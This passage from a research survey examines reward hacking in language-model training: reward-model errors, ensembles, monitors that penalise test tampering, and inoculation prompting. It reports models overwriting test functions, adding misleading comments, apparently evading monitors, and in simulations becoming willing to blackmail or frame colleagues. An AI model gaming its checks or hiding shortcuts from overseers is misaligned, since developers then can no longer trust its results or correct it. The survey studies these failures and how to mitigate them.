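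Access restrictions reduce exploits by agents that are only trying to finish a task. When Thaman tested the parts of the hardened benchmark separately, stricter output formats and protected scoring files cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricting which files the agent could read cut them by 36.9%. Combining these measures with randomised intermediate outputs and checks on each step worked much better than any one measure alone.

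### Limiting damage from a reward model's mistakes

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests two fixes for learned rewards. The first is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. With an ordinary reward model, the policy performed much better with the penalty than without it. The second is a reward model trained to be pessimistic, so that it gives lower scores where it might otherwise overestimate. The policy trained on this model did well without any penalty, even at a large KL divergence from its starting point.

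The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit an error in the reward but doesn't correct the error. If a reward model overvalues length, a penalised policy still writes longer answers, but the increase is smaller. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards succeeded without a KL penalty. Rules don't have to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses, so one of the main reasons for the penalty is weaker for rule-based rewards.

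Rare, enormous errors are a separate problem, because a policy can exploit them with almost no KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a replacement, the *Rényi divergence*. One version of it is

D₂ = log Σ π(y)² / π₀(y),

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one. Squaring π(y) makes the measure much more sensitive to a response that was once extremely rare. Take a response whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, but D₂ is about 13.8. The paper proves that a limit on this kind of divergence prevents unbounded inflation of the reward for some heavy-tailed rewards, though the proof doesn't cover the heaviest tails, such as a probability that shrinks like 1/t³.

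Early stopping is meant to end training before the reward model fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes splitting the preference data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. The policy is trained on the first model's score, and the second model is used only for measurement. When the first score keeps rising and the second stops, the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. But both halves come from the same people, so if those people overvalue confident answers, both scores will rise together. Early stopping needs a second measure that the policy isn't optimising, and for an exact metric, hidden tests can provide it.

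*Ensembles* use several reward models at once, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The most cautious version takes the lowest score. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward, but the caution can cost performance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula,

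combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each member's score and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose three reward models score an answer 8, 8 and 2. A very large β gives their mean, 6. A β close to zero gives the lowest score, 2, and β = 1 gives about 3.1.

If all three models overvalue padding and give a padded answer 8, the formula returns 8 for any β. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which even ensembles of separately pretrained models shared some failures. It also cites an experiment in which disagreement among members was only weakly related to their error, perhaps because they all came from the same language model. The need to save computation pushes designers towards such similarity. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often need extra computation, and that one way to reduce it is to give a single shared model several scoring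 heads.

New labels can correct errors that all the members of an ensemble share, as continued comparisons did in the Atari experiments, but only if the labelers notice the problem. *The Verification Horizon* also argues for fresh feedback when training coding assistants, because a frozen reward model only approximates what users want, and a stronger policy learns to exploit that approximation. The Qwen Team therefore trained directly on users' reactions.

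The team collected 125,528 work sessions by professional engineers and had a language model label each user reply as positive, neutral or negative. Training that made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely raised the score on an internal coding benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%.

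These gains are substantial, but the comparison did not include a frozen reward model, so it doesn't test the argument against using one. The feedback also came from stored logs, not from the model in training. The labels depend on a language model's reading of each reply, which can count a user's moving on to a new request as approval even when the user just hasn't noticed a fault.

### Repairing tests with a judge, and judges with a program

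The Qwen Team's bug-fixing work, also in *The Verification Horizon*, started with an exact metric, whether the code passed a test suite. The team removed later changes, which could contain the fix, from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. After these changes, attempts that tampered with the scoring code passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those passed 72.3% of the time.

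The team added two learned components. The first is a quality judge that reads each task before training and rejects it if the instructions are unclear or the tests don't match them. Against human labels, its best version had a precision of about 76% in judging whether tests and instructions matched. Filtering the tasks this way improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

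The second is a monitor that examines everything the agent did during an attempt, such as its commands, network use and edits. It looks for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page with the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects new attempts and adds any new tricks to the list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks:

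| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. But the clean rate may exaggerate the improvement, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, including passes the unmonitored model could have achieved without a shortcut. More seriously, the same monitor supplied the penalty and defined which attempts were clean, so a policy that had learned to hide a shortcut from it would have improved on both measures.

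No test suite can decide whether a web page looks good, so for interface design the Qwen Team first used a language model to score screenshots and source code against a checklist. The policy learned to raise its score by writing more and more code. The team fixed this by having a program open each page in a browser, click and type according to a prepared plan, and record what happened. A language model then judged the recording. With this reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable.

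The browser program gave the judge evidence that the policy couldn't fake by writing more code, much as Huang and colleagues used rules to decide the clear cases before a model judged the rest. The resulting reward is still learned and still has errors. The plan fixes all the actions in advance, so the recording doesn't show a fault that appears only after some other click. The judge also still reads the source code alongside the recording.

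A judge can rank models well but still be unreliable on individual outputs. The earlier checklist judge's ranking of eight models correlated strongly with the human ranking, at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judge agreed with human annotators on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. This matters because training depends on scores for individual outputs, where errors can't average out as they do in a ranking of whole models.

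For entire software projects, the team used an agent as the judge, which made further kinds of errors. It sometimes read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failures. It also sometimes ran the tests that came with the project instead of writing its own, which a policy could exploit by supplying easy tests. With better instructions, the judge picked the best of several projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but a still more detailed version lowered this to 59.6%.

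### Penalising or discarding detected cheats

*Steering RL Training*, an online research report, compares several ways of using a monitor. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace it with one that always passed. Before this training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps without any intervention, it cheated in about 79%.

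The researchers either penalized detected cheats or *screened* them, leaving them out of the training update. They used three main monitors: an exact check against the full test suite, an AI judge, and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They ran each combination three times.

With the exact check, cheating ended at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both groups also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers didn't expect. The slight rise under screening probably came from answers that were correct but also replaced the test function. These didn't count as cheats, so they still earned reward, which reinforced replacing the function. Few developers could copy this result, because anyone who can run the full tests beyond the agent's reach can use them as the reward instead.

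The learned monitors were less reliable under screening. The model learned to cheat in one of the three runs with the probe and two of the three with the AI judge. With the probe used as a penalty, training ended at 0% cheating, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With a penalty from the exact check and 10% of its verdicts flipped, cheating averaged 15%, but that average comes from a single bad run.

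Even with a good monitor, cheating can earn more than honest work on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer or a cheat earns 1 point, and the monitor deducts 1 point for each cheat it detects. If it catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.1 points on average. Honest work earns an average of 0.2 points on problems the model solves 20% of the time, but only 0.05 on problems it solves 5% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers the average for cheating to −0.8, but it also doubles the points deducted from every honest answer that the monitor flags by mistake. In the experiments, less accurate monitors were associated with worse programming.

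The AI judge's accuracy in spotting cheats was 67% on a prepared set of answers and about 50% during training. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one run the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at long answers. In another, the model added misleading comments to its code. *Steering RL Training* treats these as possible signs that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but there were too few runs to be sure. Penalising a model's visible reasoning about cheating carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

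*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, extends this kind of comparison beyond code. It trains the same small model in a coding environment where the model can overwrite the tests, and on medical conversations where part of the reward is for flattering the user. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole.

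### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Because the model cheats with permission, it may be less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. It may therefore cheat less once the permission is gone, or at least not extend the behaviour to other kinds of misconduct.

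The evidence that inoculation reduces cheating is mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated runs ended with little cheating and others with almost as much as possible, and the most protective prompt also hurt programming performance the most. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely taught models to give the right answer, which they must do to stop agreeing with a user's false claim.

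Inoculation has done better at stopping cheating from spreading to other misconduct, which was the main benefit in Anthropic's 2025 study. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced that benefit with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating. With or without the inoculation prompt, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Those trained without the prompt also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios, while those trained with it had misconduct scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

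Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then endorsed this view in interviews and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misconduct measure, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by models that learned to cheat without the documents or the prompt. So a model's stated approval of a shortcut is poor evidence that learning the shortcut will be harmless.

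Not every replication has found a benefit from inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny report that this replication showed no improvement. Anthropic warns that a good prompt is hard to choose in advance and that the effect sometimes fades with longer training. According to Mallen, the best prompts in supervised training describe the exact shortcut, so the developer has to know it beforehand. More general prompts have worked in reinforcement learning.

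Inoculation can also tie misconduct to a context instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told it to do so. When they asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. In other experiments, harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be truthful, also triggered misconduct. An ordinary safety test could miss such behaviour. All of these experiments used supervised training, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

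Part of the apparent protection may come from this same effect. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is gone. This doesn't seem to explain all of the protection, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation helped more than placebo prompts did. In its experiments, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

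Inoculation acts on the policy, so it could in principle be used with any scorer. But it leaves the exploit in the reward, so a developer who wants working software still has to fix the tests.

### When one repair is enough

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable, which is too strong as a universal claim. The sorting specification that requires an ordered permutation of the input allows only one output, so even a more capable policy can't find a wrong output that passes. Such a reward can still stop being useful once every attempt passes, which the paper counts as a second way for rewards to fail. The policy then needs harder problems, which the same check can grade.

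Some single repairs to imperfect rewards have also kept working, including the fix for NERO's wall-climbing bug and Helff and colleagues' stricter checker for the train puzzles. Each has only had to work against one kind of policy on one narrow task, so either might fail against a much stronger policy.

The Qwen Team's results don't settle the question either. The team kept updating its monitor and compared the outcome with a run that had no monitor, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the updates from the benefit of monitoring. A run that kept the original list of patterns unchanged would have tested the claim directly.

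Continual repair is most justified where agents have many possible actions and the designer can't list every bad one. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations develop along with the models. In the kernel benchmark contest, the attacker repeatedly found another exploit after one was blocked.
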